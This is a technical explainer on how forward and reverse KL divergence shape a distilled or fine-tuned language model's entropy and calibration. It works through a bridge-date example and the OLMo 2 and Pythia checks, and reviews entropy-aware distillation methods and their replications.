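# Forward and Reverse KL: How Imitation Preserves or Collapses a Teacher's Uncertainty

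## A teacher's uncertainty and the two KL divergences

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced it in 1951. Unlike an ordinary distance, it usually changes when you swap the two distributions. Machine-learning researchers call the two orderings forward KL and reverse KL.

The difference matters for language models because much of their training is imitation. Training adjusts a student model's parameters so that its outputs resemble a teacher's, and a KL divergence measures how closely they match. The teacher may be a larger model (this is called distillation), one person, or the many people whose writing makes up a data set. Below, $p$ is the teacher's distribution over outputs and $q$ is the student's.

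Teachers are often uncertain, and groups of teachers disagree. A student can preserve, exaggerate or lose that uncertainty, depending partly on the direction of the KL divergence.

### From next tokens to whole texts

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it takes the text so far, the prefix, and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results, so every probability is above zero and they add up to one. The model draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the prefix and repeats the process.

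Because the probabilities of successive tokens multiply, a distribution over next tokens fixes a distribution over whole texts. With $x$ for the prompt and $y_t$ for the token in position $t$ of the text $y$,

$$p(y\mid x)=\prod_{t}p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

If the three tokens of an answer have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, each given the tokens before it, the answer's probability is their product, 0.36. Small differences on each token therefore compound over a long text. If a student gives every token of a 100-token text a probability 1% lower than the teacher's (in relative terms), it gives the whole text 37% of the probability that the teacher does.

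Imitating a teacher means bringing the student's next-token distribution closer to the teacher's at each prefix. An engineer can read the full distribution if the teacher is a model, but a person's text shows only the words they chose, not the alternatives they considered.

The rest of this section uses one example. Someone asks what year a bridge opened. One archive lists 1931, another lists 1933, and almost nothing supports 1932. We treat each year as a single token and suppose that the teacher gives 1931, 1932 and 1933 the probabilities (0.49, 0.02, 0.49).

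### Where a teacher's doubt sits

This teacher's uncertainty lies in the spread of its answers. Out of a hundred replies, about 49 give 1931 and about 49 give 1933. No single reply expresses doubt, so a user who asks once sees an answer stated as fact. If the model always outputs its most probable token, even a user who asks a hundred times will see only one year.

A different teacher might hedge in words, writing "probably 1931, though some records have 1933" every time, so that someone who reads only one reply can see the uncertainty. A third possibility is stated confidence, a hedge that includes a number, such as "1931, 50% sure". The number lets us check the hedge against results.

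The spread of a teacher's replies and the hedging within them can vary independently. A teacher that writes the same hedged sentence every time has no spread but still expresses doubt, and a student that collapses onto the teacher's most common reply would copy that hedge exactly. If the teacher hedges in one reply out of five, the same collapse removes hedging altogether. If the teacher hedges in four out of five, the collapsed student always hedges, which is more than the teacher does. A student that loses spread therefore takes on the teacher's majority habit, which may or may not make its prose overconfident.

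Some of the spread in a model's output distribution also doesn't reflect uncertainty. "It opened in 1931" and "The year was 1931" are different texts with the same content, so a model can alternate between them while being sure of the year.

### Fidelity, calibration and their measures

Whether a student has kept its teacher's uncertainty also depends on which standard we use, fidelity or calibration. Fidelity is how closely the student matches the teacher. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct.

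A student can have perfect fidelity to its teacher and still be poorly calibrated. Suppose a teacher puts 90% on each of its answers to a set of yes-or-no questions and gets 60% of them right. A perfect copy of this teacher is equally overconfident. A student that puts 60% on the same answers is better calibrated, because its confidence matches its success rate, but both directions of KL penalize it for differing from the teacher.

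Researchers usually measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, find the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 45 right, and gives another 40 with 60% confidence and gets 26 right. The gaps are 15 and 5 percentage points, so the ECE is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 points. The confidence may be the probability the model assigns to its answer or the confidence it states in its reply, and the two can give quite different ECEs for the same model. A model can also have an ECE of zero when its confidence doesn't help distinguish its correct answers from its wrong ones, as when it gives every answer 50% confidence and gets half of them right.

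Calibration needs a truth to compare with, such as the bridge's opening date. But a supervisor may be unsure which of two outcomes is better, or a population may split 60 to 40 on a moral question, and then there is no established answer to check against. For such value uncertainty, fidelity is usually the only one of the two standards we can apply.

Tests of mathematical reasoning can also show whether a student's answers have lost variety. The model attempts each problem $k$ times. Avg@k is the average accuracy over the attempts, and Pass@k is the chance that at least one of them succeeds. Suppose one student solves each of two problems on half of its attempts, while another always solves the easier problem and never solves the harder one. Avg@8 is 50% for both, but Pass@8 is 99.6% for the first student (assuming independent attempts) and 50% for the second. A falling Pass@k with a steady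 Avg@k is therefore a sign that answers have become less varied. However, it is a poor measure of whether a student expresses doubt when it is unsure, since the first student may give eight different answers with complete confidence each time.

### Entropy and the two divergences

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

$$H(p)=-\sum_y p(y)\log p(y).$$

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. For $n$ possible outputs, it ranges from zero, when one output is certain, to $\log n$, when all are equally likely. A fair coin therefore has an entropy of $\log 2$, or about 0.69 nats. Raising $e$ to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of outputs, which is often easier to picture. The bridge teacher has an entropy of 0.78 nats, or about 2.2 effective answers.

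Entropy varies widely from one token to the next. Kim and Baek (2026), in *Explain in Your Own Words*, plotted it along the reasoning of student models and found peaks several times as high as the average, mostly early in the text, where the model settles on an approach. An average over all tokens can therefore hide a loss of entropy at the few positions where the model had a real choice.

The forward KL divergence is

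$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)},$$

and the reverse KL divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}.$$

The key difference between the two divergences is the probability that multiplies each logarithm. In forward KL it is the teacher's probability, so the sum is an average over the teacher's outputs. An output that is common in the teacher and rare in the student adds a large amount to the divergence, which grows without limit as the student's probability for that output approaches zero. Reverse KL is an average over the student's outputs, and it heavily penalises those that the teacher would almost never produce. An answer that the student never produces adds nothing to the sum, even if the teacher produces it often. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Jin, Min and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as the source of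 lost diversity.

### One teacher, two imperfect students

Suppose the student cannot copy the bridge teacher exactly and must be one of two students. Student A puts nearly all its probability on 1931, with a distribution of (0.94, 0.03, 0.03). Student B spreads its probability evenly, with (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The table gives each year's contribution to each divergence, in nats.

| | 1931 | 1932 | 1933 | Total |
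|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL, student A | −0.32 | −0.01 | 1.37 | 1.04 |
| Forward KL, student B | 0.19 | −0.06 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| Reverse KL, student A | 0.61 | 0.01 | −0.08 | 0.54 |
| Reverse KL, student B | −0.13 | 0.94 | −0.13 | 0.68 |

Forward KL is lower for B, so training that minimises it ends at B. Nearly all of A's forward KL comes from 1933, which the teacher gives as its answer half the time and A almost never does. Reverse KL is lower for A. B's reverse KL comes entirely from 1932, which B gives in a third of its replies and the teacher in one out of fifty. A's low probability for 1933 raises its forward KL but slightly lowers its reverse KL.

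Neither student matches the teacher's uncertainty. The teacher's entropy is 0.78 nats, while A's is 0.27 (1.3 effective answers) and B's is 1.10 (exactly 3). Student A, trained with reverse KL, is nearly certain of one answer, although the teacher was not. Student B, trained with forward KL, keeps both of the teacher's serious candidates but adds a third that the teacher had almost ruled out. With a student this limited, forward KL exaggerates the teacher's doubt rather than preserving it.

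Reverse KL's preference for A is also less robust than its reputation suggests. If the teacher changes slightly, to (0.48, 0.04, 0.48), reverse KL becomes 0.54 for A and 0.46 for B, so both directions now favour B. For these two students, the switch happens when the teacher's probability for 1932 passes about 3%. Reverse KL settles on one of two rival answers only if the teacher also gives almost no probability to the answers between them.

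### Where the terms come from

This contrast is older than large language models and comes from variational inference, a set of methods for finding a simple distribution close to one that is too complicated to compute with. Different algorithms define "close" differently. *Divergence measures and message passing* (Minka, 2005) explains that mean-field methods minimise what this report calls reverse KL, while expectation propagation minimises forward KL.

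The standard picture comes from Minka, who fitted a single bell curve to a distribution with two humps, one tall and narrow, the other short and wide. Minka varied the parameter of a family of divergences that includes both KLs. At one extreme, the best curve sat on the hump with the larger total probability, not the taller one. At the other, it stretched across the whole distribution. A peak of a distribution is called a mode, so Minka called the tendency to settle on one peak "mode-seeking". Minka also used two older terms from Frey and colleagues (2000), "exclusive" for divergences whose fits leave out parts of the distribution and "inclusive" for those whose fits tend to cover all of it. The opposite of mode-seeking is now called mode-covering, or mass-covering. *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) applies these terms to language models, calling a fit mode-seeking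 if it captures one mode and mode-covering if it covers them all.

A second example of Minka's is closer to text because it involves discrete choices that depend on each other. Two variables, $x$ and $y$, must be equal. Both are 0 with probability 1/4 and both are 1 with probability 3/4. The approximation has to treat them as independent, so it cannot represent the dependence between them. Under forward KL, the best approximation keeps the right odds for each variable taken alone but puts 3/8 of its probability on pairs that cannot occur. Under reverse KL, it avoids impossible pairs by making $x$ and $y$ both equal to 1 with certainty. Minka points out that this is odd, because $y$ carries no new information about $x$, yet including it raises the belief that $x$ is 1 from 75% to 100%.

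Minka concluded that none of the approximations "is inherently superior", because the choice depends on which properties of the original one wants to preserve. The same seems true of imitation. A student that writes computer code may need to learn only one reliable way of doing things from its teacher, but a student that reports on a disputed question needs to preserve the competing answers.

### Fine-tuning as forward KL

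Nobody who fine-tunes a model on example texts has to write down a KL divergence, but they minimise one all the same. Supervised fine-tuning takes texts by the teacher and raises the student's log-probability of each. On average over the teacher's texts, the loss is

$$-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\left[\log q(y)\right]=H(p)+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q).$$

The teacher's entropy $H(p)$ does not change when the student does, so lowering the loss means lowering forward KL. This holds even for human teachers, whose probabilities nobody can observe. Zucchet and Linderman (*Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*, 2026) therefore also treat pretraining on internet text as distillation, with an implicit teacher behind the data.

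The equivalence holds on average, but a real data set is finite. The bridge teacher answers "1932" 2% of the time, so there is a 36% chance that this answer never appears in fifty replies. A behaviour this rare can be missing from the sample before any divergence is applied.

The same formula appears in statistics, in the problem of how to pay forecasters so that they report what they believe. The logarithmic score pays the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. If a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 70%, reporting 70% earns −0.61 on average, which is the highest average of any report. Reporting 90% earns −0.76 on average, and reporting 100% risks an infinite loss. A simpler rule that pays the probability itself does not reward honesty. Under that rule, an honest 70% earns 0.58 on average and a false 100% earns 0.70, so the forecaster does better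 by exaggerating.

A score is strictly proper if only the true distribution maximizes its expected value. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) traces the subject to meteorology and credits the logarithmic score, one of many proper scores, to a 1952 paper by Good. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) splits the expected loss of such rules into an entropy and a divergence. The divergence is forward KL for the logarithmic score and a squared distance for the Brier score, which uses squared errors. The logarithmic score depends only on the probability of the outcome that occurred. According to *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), a study of forecasting tournaments, no other proper score has this property when there are more than two possible outcomes. The property is convenient for training on text, where the only evidence is the one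 token the teacher wrote.

The same study interprets the score in terms of a gambler's fortune. If a gambler with the correct probabilities bets optimally against a bookmaker, the expected logarithm of the growth factor of the gambler's bank is the KL divergence between their two distributions. An infinite penalty corresponds to going bankrupt by staking the whole bank on the wrong outcome.

A proper score rewards a forecaster for reporting the true distribution of whatever produces the outcomes. *AlphaBet* (2026) applies such scores to language models that forecast events, where the outcomes come from the world. At the optimum, the model reports exactly the probabilities supported by the evidence it has gathered, though it may have missed other available evidence. In imitation, the outcomes are the teacher's own words, so the best possible student forecasts the teacher honestly. If the teacher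 is wrong about bridges, the student will predict that error.

### Whose text, and when the direction matters

Distillation compares the teacher and student at a given prefix. The prefixes come from the teacher's texts in off-policy distillation and from the student's own texts in on-policy distillation, where the teacher's probabilities are used to correct the student token by token. On-policy distillation is useful in practice because, after training, the student must continue its own text, including mistakes that the teacher would never have made, and off-policy training doesn't prepare it for that.

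The choice of prefixes is easy to confuse with the choice of divergence. Forward KL between whole texts averages over the teacher's texts, which makes training off-policy, while reverse KL averages over the student's, which makes it on-policy. Zucchet and Linderman separate the two choices by comparing next-token distributions, so that either direction of KL can be used with either source of prefixes. On-policy distillation commonly uses reverse KL, and when such a student turns out less varied than its teacher, we can't tell from an experiment that changed both the divergence and the prefixes which of them was responsible.

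Both divergences are zero when the student is a perfect copy of the teacher and positive otherwise, so a student with enough capacity and training would match the teacher under either one. For a bridge student with probabilities (0.50, 0.02, 0.48), which is already close to the teacher, forward and reverse KL are both 0.0002 nats. Zucchet and Linderman prove that near the teacher, the two move the student's parameters in the same direction by nearly the same amount.

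So the direction matters only for a student that cannot match its teacher or has not yet done so. The most common obstacle is size, as a small model may lack the parameters to reproduce a large one at every prefix. Kim and Baek compare this to a middle-school pupil copying the solutions of a final-year university student. Even a student that could match its teacher will fall short if it starts far away and trains only briefly. The direction of the divergence then determines what kind of error remains, and under forward KL the error appears as extra entropy. For example, Student B's entropy exceeds the teacher's by 0.32 nats, which is also its forward KL.

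## How the divergence sets a student's entropy

Student B's extra entropy matches its forward KL because of a general rule. Zucchet and Linderman prove that once training with forward KL has settled, the student's average entropy exceeds the teacher's by exactly the remaining divergence. This rule doesn't hold for reverse KL, which usually leaves the student with less entropy than the teacher but can leave it with more if the task is hard enough.

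### A student with too many contexts to memorise

Minka's bell curve on two humps is still the usual picture of the two directions, but its outputs are continuous and it contains no neural network. Zucchet and Linderman use a toy model that outputs probabilities over tokens instead. Each context (a prompt and the text so far) has a fixed random vector $e_i$ of 128 numbers. The student turns this vector into a next-token distribution with a single matrix of weights, $W$:

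$$q(\cdot\mid i)=\mathrm{softmax}(We_i).$$

This is in effect the last layer of a language model, with random vectors in place of everything the earlier layers would compute.

The teacher has a separate random distribution for each context, so there is no pattern to learn and the student can only memorise. By default there are 2,048 contexts and 64 tokens. To match the teacher everywhere, the student would have to fit about 129,000 probabilities with about 8,000 weights shared across contexts. The task gets harder when there are more contexts or when the teacher's distributions are more spread out. By default the teacher's effective number of tokens varies from 1 to 16 between contexts.

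The toy model leaves out sequences but keeps the comparison between student and teacher at a given context. The omission is less serious than it seems, because the usual training code ignores how the student's weights affect which prefixes come up, so each update is just an average of such comparisons at separate contexts.

After 40,000 training steps, students with few contexts had copied the teacher almost perfectly, and the direction of the KL made no difference. With more contexts, forward KL always left the student with more entropy than the teacher. Reverse KL left the student with less entropy than the teacher, unless there were too many contexts or the teacher was too spread out, in which case it also left the student with more.

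### Why forward KL adds entropy

The proof considers one small change to the student, which is to multiply all its logits by the same factor. Logits are the scores that go into the softmax. If $z_j$ is the logit of token $j$ in some context, then

$$\log q_j=z_j-\log Z,\qquad Z=\sum_k e^{z_k}.$$

Multiplying every logit by $1+\varepsilon$ sharpens the distribution if $\varepsilon$ is positive and flattens it if $\varepsilon$ is negative. Apart from a constant, the forward KL in this context becomes

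$$\ell(\varepsilon)=-(1+\varepsilon)\sum_j p_j z_j+\log\sum_j e^{(1+\varepsilon)z_j}.$$

Its slope at $\varepsilon=0$ is the student's average logit minus the teacher's average of the same logits:

$$g=\sum_j q_j z_j-\sum_j p_j z_j.$$

At an optimum, no small change to the weights can lower the average loss. Rescaling the last layer is one such change, so $g$ must average zero over the contexts. Since $\log Z$ is the same for every token, it cancels, and we can write $g$ with $\log q_j$ in place of $z_j$:

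$$g=\sum_j q_j\log q_j-\sum_j p_j\log q_j=-H(q)+H(p)+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q).$$

Setting the average of $g$ to zero gives the identity. With a bar for the average over contexts,

$$\overline{H(q)}=\overline{H(p)}+\overline{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}.$$

A KL divergence is never negative, so the student's average entropy can't be below the teacher's.

Student A is not at an optimum, because its entropy is 0.27 nats while the teacher's entropy plus A's forward KL is 1.82. A could therefore lower its forward KL by flattening its logits. If training could change only the logits' scale, A would move from (0.94, 0.03, 0.03) to (0.49, 0.255, 0.255). Its entropy would then be 1.05 nats, equal to the teacher's 0.78 plus the remaining KL of 0.27.

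The right-hand side of the identity is also the cross-entropy, the loss that supervised fine-tuning minimises. A model's entropy is the loss it would have if its own probabilities were correct. So at a forward-KL optimum, the student's entropy equals its actual loss on average. In this sense the extra entropy is a form of calibration. A weak student predicts its teacher less well than a strong one, and its probabilities are correspondingly more spread out.

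### What the average can hide

The identity holds for models with a softmax output if training can rescale the last layer, as it can in standard language models. Training must also have reached a stationary point of the average loss. The identity applies only to averages over the training contexts. The student doesn't have to be close to the teacher, and the prefixes can come from either model as long as the calculation treats them as fixed.

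The identity holds only on average, so a student can still be overconfident on individual questions. Suppose a student can't tell two yes-or-no questions apart, and the teacher answers yes 95% of the time to one and 55% to the other. Forward KL is lowest when the student answers yes 75% of the time to both, which makes it overconfident on the second.

| | Teacher's entropy | Student's entropy | Forward KL |
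|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher says yes 95% of the time | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| Teacher says yes 55% of the time | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Average | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.12 |

The averages satisfy the identity, and the student has more entropy than the teacher on average. But on the question where the teacher is almost evenly split, the student is more confident than the teacher. If only a few questions in a data set are disputed, a student could lose the teacher's uncertainty on all of them while its average entropy rose.

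A more flexible network is less prone to this. Zucchet and Linderman show that the identity holds in each context separately if the network can rescale its logits in that context without changing them in others. A large network may come close to this. The student in the example can't rescale its logits for one question alone, because it gives both questions the same logits.

### The check on OLMo 2 and Pythia

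Pretraining on internet text minimises forward KL to an implicit teacher, so the identity should apply to ordinary language models. Nobody can measure that teacher's entropy, but the cross-entropy form of the identity requires only the model and its training text. A model's average entropy should equal its average loss. Real training runs often stop before the loss is flat, so it wasn't obvious that this would hold.

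Zucchet and Linderman checked whether entropy matches loss in OLMo 2 and Pythia, two model families with public training data. They used OLMo 2 models with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, and eight Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion. Entropy matched loss closely in both families at the end of pretraining. It also matched in the OLMo 2 models after supervised fine-tuning, when measured on the fine-tuning data. Since larger models have lower losses, they also have lower entropy.

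The match fails for fine-tuned models on the pretraining data, which they no longer train on. It holds for pretrained models on the fine-tuning data, which they haven't trained on yet, though the theory doesn't guarantee that. So we can infer little from the identity about a fine-tuned model's confidence on text unlike its latest training data, and many users' questions are unlike that data.

Fine-tuning also lowered the entropy of the OLMo 2 models everywhere, even though it uses forward KL. The theory allows this because forward KL raises entropy only relative to the teacher, and the fine-tuning texts are much less varied than the internet. Fine-tuning a model on uniform, confident answers should therefore make it confident, whichever divergence is used.

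The paper concludes that pretrained models err by giving some probability to text that people wouldn't write, rather than by being too sure of the most likely words. This seems true on average, but the data can't rule out overconfidence in particular contexts.

### Reverse KL can lower entropy or raise it

Reverse KL splits into two parts that pull in opposite directions:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=-\sum_j q_j\log p_j-H(q).$$

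Reverse KL is the cross-entropy $-\sum q \log p$ minus the student's entropy. The cross-entropy is lowest when the student puts all its probability on the teacher's most likely token, while the entropy term favours spreading out. The two terms balance at $q=p$ if the student can represent the teacher. If it can't, the student often concentrates on a few tokens that are likely under the teacher, because putting probability on tokens the teacher almost never produces adds a large penalty.

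The rescaling argument gives no entropy rule here. It only limits how much the student's log-probabilities can vary from token to token. What remains is an equation that is true of any student:

$$H(q)=H(p)+\Delta-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p).$$

$\Delta$ measures how unlikely the student's outputs are under the teacher's probabilities, compared with the teacher's own outputs. For student A, $\Delta$ is 0.03 and the reverse KL is 0.54, so A's entropy is 0.51 nats below the teacher's. For student B, $\Delta$ is 1.00 and the reverse KL is 0.68, so B's entropy is 0.32 nats above the teacher's.

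Even a student trained to its reverse-KL optimum can have higher or lower entropy than its teacher. For the student that can only rescale A's logits, reverse KL gives a distribution of about (0.71, 0.14, 0.14), with an entropy of 0.80 nats. This is slightly above the teacher's 0.78 but much lower than the 1.05 the student reaches under forward KL.

With a nearly flat teacher, the preference for concentration disappears. All tokens then cost about the same, so only the entropy term has much effect. Zucchet and Linderman show that in this limit both KLs reduce to the same squared distance between logits, and therefore have the same optimum. With $h$ numbers in each context vector, $n$ contexts and $d$ tokens, the entropy gap in the toy model is approximately

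$$\overline{H(q)}-\overline{H(p)}\approx\left(1-\frac{h}{n}\right)\left(\log d-\overline{H(p)}\right).$$

With the default 128 numbers and 2,048 contexts, the student loses about 94% of the teacher's remaining preference. If the teacher's entropy is 0.10 nats below a uniform distribution's, the student's is only about 0.006 below. In their experiments with real language models, the authors never saw reverse KL raise average entropy, but they expect it to raise entropy in some individual contexts.

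### Mixed divergences and shortened vocabularies

Engineers often use a divergence between the two, the generalised Jensen-Shannon divergence. It compares teacher and student with a mixture of both, $m=\lambda p+(1-\lambda)q$:

$$\mathrm{JS}_\lambda=\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m).$$

After rescaling, the $\lambda$-weighted divergence approaches forward KL as $\lambda$ goes to 0 and reverse KL as $\lambda$ goes to 1. Early in training in the toy model, the student's entropy falls smoothly as $\lambda$ rises. At convergence it falls abruptly, so a small change in $\lambda$ can move a student from more entropy than its teacher to less. The value of $\lambda$ at which this drop occurs depends on the task, and larger values raise entropy only on harder tasks. A value of $\lambda$ that works in a short run may therefore give a very different entropy in a long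 one.

Summing over the whole vocabulary at every position takes a lot of computation, so many implementations use only the $k$ most probable tokens. They can either discard the remaining probability and renormalise the rest to sum to one, or keep it as one extra category, called a "tail bucket".

Suppose we keep only the bridge teacher's top two years, 1931 and 1933. After renormalising, the teacher and student B both have the distribution (0.5, 0.5), so the loss is zero even though B answers 1932 in a third of its replies. With a tail bucket for the remaining years, B's forward KL is still 0.32.

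In the toy model, the effect of $k$ on entropy depends on whether the top $k$ come from the student or the teacher. When Zucchet and Linderman used the student's top $k$, reducing $k$ raised entropy with a tail bucket but hardly changed it with renormalising. The pattern early in training was the opposite when they used the teacher's top $k$. Two runs that are both described as using "forward KL" can therefore produce students with noticeably different entropy.

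### Tokens where the teacher is undecided

Jin and colleagues looked specifically at the few tokens where the teacher's entropy is high, because an average over all tokens can hide them.

They began with their own toy experiment, which had one context and 80 tokens. Five tokens had higher logits than most of the others. The teacher's distribution was sharply peaked in one version and spread out in the other. At each training step, the student drew one token $x$ from its current ten most probable and received the reward $\log p(x)-\log q(x)$, a one-sample estimate of negative reverse KL. The reward then raised or lowered that token's logit.

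The student's most likely token changed about 7 times during training with the peaked teacher and 84 times with the spread-out teacher. With the spread-out teacher, the set of the student's ten most likely tokens also never stabilized. The student ended up concentrating its probability on a few of the teacher's most likely tokens.

The paper attributes the student's failure to match the spread-out teacher to reverse KL, but the restriction to ten tokens probably accounts for much of it. By my estimate, this teacher has about 45 effective tokens, and its ten most likely tokens hold only about half of its probability. Even a student with those ten in exactly the right proportions gives each about twice the teacher's probability, so every reward is negative. Each draw then lowers the drawn token's logit, until another token replaces it in the top ten. With the peaked teacher, this problem hardly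 arises because ten tokens hold nearly all the probability. If the student could use all 80 tokens and the loss were an exact sum, reverse KL would lead it to match either teacher.

The evidence from real models doesn't depend on that restriction. Jin and colleagues distilled Qwen3-8B into Qwen3-1.7B-Base, using on-policy distillation with reverse KL, and had both models solve problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The teacher's entropy was at least 1.0 nat on 18.5% of its tokens, compared with 6.8% for the student. Each model's entropy was measured on its own text, so part of the difference may come from differences in the text.

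This seems to conflict with the result that both directions agree for a flat teacher, but I think the conflict is mostly in the wording. An entropy of 1.0 nat corresponds to fewer than three effective tokens, out of about 150,000 in Qwen3's vocabulary. Such a teacher spreads most of its probability over a few tokens and gives almost none to the rest, and in that case reverse KL tends to concentrate the student on one of the few. The flat-teacher result applies to a teacher that spreads its probability almost evenly over the whole vocabulary.

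The experiments also differ in that Zucchet and Linderman compare exact losses at convergence, while Jin and colleagues use noisy one-token estimates during training. Neither paper changes only how the loss is estimated, so we can't tell how much the noise contributes.

### Adding forward KL at those tokens

Jin and colleagues propose entropy-aware on-policy distillation to preserve the teacher's uncertainty. It uses reverse KL at every token and adds forward KL where the teacher's entropy exceeds 0.8. They compute forward KL over the teacher's 16 most likely tokens. In their runs, forward KL eventually applied to 15–20% of tokens.

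If the entropy is in nats, an even choice between two tokens (0.69) and the bridge teacher (0.78) both fall below the threshold. The rule helps with choices among several continuations, but the student is still trained with reverse KL when the teacher is simply split between two answers.

Compared with plain on-policy distillation, the method raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks by 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points, depending on the student's size. Pass@8 rose by an average of 1.4 points for the student with 0.6 billion parameters, 2.4 for the one with 1.7 billion and 5.1 for the one with 4 billion. We would expect these larger gains in Pass@8 if the students had kept more variety.

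The placement of forward KL also seemed to matter. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the 1.7-billion-parameter student had a Pass@8 of 87.6% with the proposed rule, compared with 86.2% with forward KL added at every token and 84.8% with it added at a random fifth of them. A student can also have the right amount of entropy but be unsure about the wrong things. A simple bonus for high entropy kept the student's overall entropy about as high as the proposed rule did, but the student matched the teacher less well at the undecided tokens and mostly scored lower.

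The accuracy gains have not replicated well. *Learning What to Imitate* (2026) includes a comparison with the same teacher, student and training problems, averaged over three training runs. The table shows the change in percentage points from plain on-policy distillation to the entropy-aware version.

| Benchmark | Average accuracy, Jin and colleagues | Pass@8, Jin and colleagues | Average accuracy, *Learning What to Imitate* | Pass@8, *Learning What to Imitate* |
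|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | +1.0 | +2.8 | −1.4 | −0.6 |
| AIME 2024 | +2.1 | +3.3 | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| Minerva | +0.3 | +3.7 | −0.1 | +0.6 |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the original's gain of 3.3 points is a single extra problem. The re-run drew 64 answers per problem instead of 8, which makes its figures less noisy, so I would trust it more on accuracy. The re-run does support the claim about entropy, which was highest with forward KL alone, lowest with plain on-policy distillation, and in between with the entropy-aware method.

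A second re-test produced less clear results. In *Rethinking Reverse KL as Adaptive Entropy Distillation*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained three pairs of models to follow instructions. Judged by word overlap with reference answers, the entropy-aware method did better than plain reverse KL for one pair and worse for the other two. The average gap between the teacher's and the student's entropy, measured at each token of the teacher's replies, was larger with the entropy-aware method for all three pairs, by between 0.02 and 0.19. In mathematics, the entropy-aware method averaged 41% accuracy on MATH500, compared with 15% for plain reverse KL. However, the baseline may have trained badly, since Jin and colleagues got 50% from plain on-policy distillation with a similar student.

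### Heads, tails and repairs to reverse KL

An earlier paper, *Rethinking Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Tao and colleagues, 2024), argued that mode-seeking and mode-covering don't really appear in the distillation of language models, and that both directions lead to the same student given enough passes through the data. In practice training is too short for that, so the students differ because of what they learn first. In the early passes, forward KL mainly fits the likely tokens at the head of the distribution, while reverse KL mainly fits the unlikely ones in the tail.

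The gradients partly explain this. Forward KL pushes on the logit of token $j$ in proportion to $q_j-p_j$, a difference that can be large only if one of the models gives the token substantial probability. Reverse KL pushes in proportion to

$$q_j\left(\log\frac{q_j}{p_j}-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\right),$$

which depends on the ratio of the probabilities as well as on $q_j$ itself. If the student gives a rare token a hundred times the teacher's probability, reverse KL can push it down more than four times as hard as forward KL does. Both pushes are still small, because $q_j$ is small, and a token that the student almost never produces gets almost no push from reverse KL.

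The claim that both directions end in the same place assumes that the student can match its teacher. Zucchet and Linderman's toy students can't, and the two divergences leave them with different entropies however long they train. Vocabulary size also matters. Luong, Tran and Chen (2026), in *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation*, fitted a toy teacher with each divergence. After 300 passes, the results were similar with 1,000 tokens, but forward KL was still well behind with 50,000.

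The same paper identifies a reason why reverse KL makes students overconfident. Let $m$ be the token that actually comes next in the training text. Reverse KL splits into a term for how much probability $m$ gets and a term for how the other tokens share the rest:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathrm{KL}(\tilde q_m\,\|\,\tilde p_m)+(1-q_m)\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat q\,\|\,\hat p).$$

Here $\tilde q_m$ is the two-way distribution between $m$ and everything else, and $\hat q$ is the distribution among the other tokens. Because the part of the loss for the other tokens is multiplied by $1-q_m$, a student with the wrong distribution among them can shrink that part by raising $q_m$, without correcting the distribution.

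For example, the rescaled bridge student (0.49, 0.255, 0.255) gives 1931 exactly the teacher's probability but divides the rest evenly between 1932 and 1933. If 1931 is the next token in the text, forward KL doesn't change 1931's logit. Reverse KL raises it, so the student becomes too sure of 1931 because it is wrong about the other two years.

In distillation on fixed texts, Luong and colleagues found that students trained with reverse KL had an average confidence of 0.91, higher than the teacher's, compared with 0.75 for students trained with forward KL. The reverse KL students' outputs were also less varied, with a share of distinct word pairs of 0.60 compared with 0.755 for forward KL.

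Their repair, diversity-aware reverse KL, replaces $1-q_m$ with a constant, so raising $q_m$ no longer hides errors in the other tokens. Average benchmark scores rose by 1.0 to 2.0 points over plain reverse KL for all three students tested. However, the share of distinct word pairs rose only to 0.62, so most of the gap in variety between reverse and forward KL remained. The repair looks more useful for improving quality than for preserving the teacher's range of answers.

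Li and colleagues change reverse KL in another way, by giving its two parts unequal weights. With weight $w$ on fitting the teacher and $1-w$ on the student's entropy, the best possible student is no longer a copy of the teacher. Its probabilities are proportional to

$$p_j^{\,w/(1-w)}.$$

Equal weights give the teacher's own distribution. A larger $w$ makes it sharper, and a smaller $w$ makes it flatter. The method lowers $w$ as the teacher's entropy rises, but its formula puts $w$ below one half only when that entropy is more than half the maximum possible. Below that threshold, the distribution is sharper than the teacher's, so the method doesn't preserve the teacher's uncertainty. For GPT-2, one of the models tested, the threshold is about 5.4 nats, or over 200 effective tokens.

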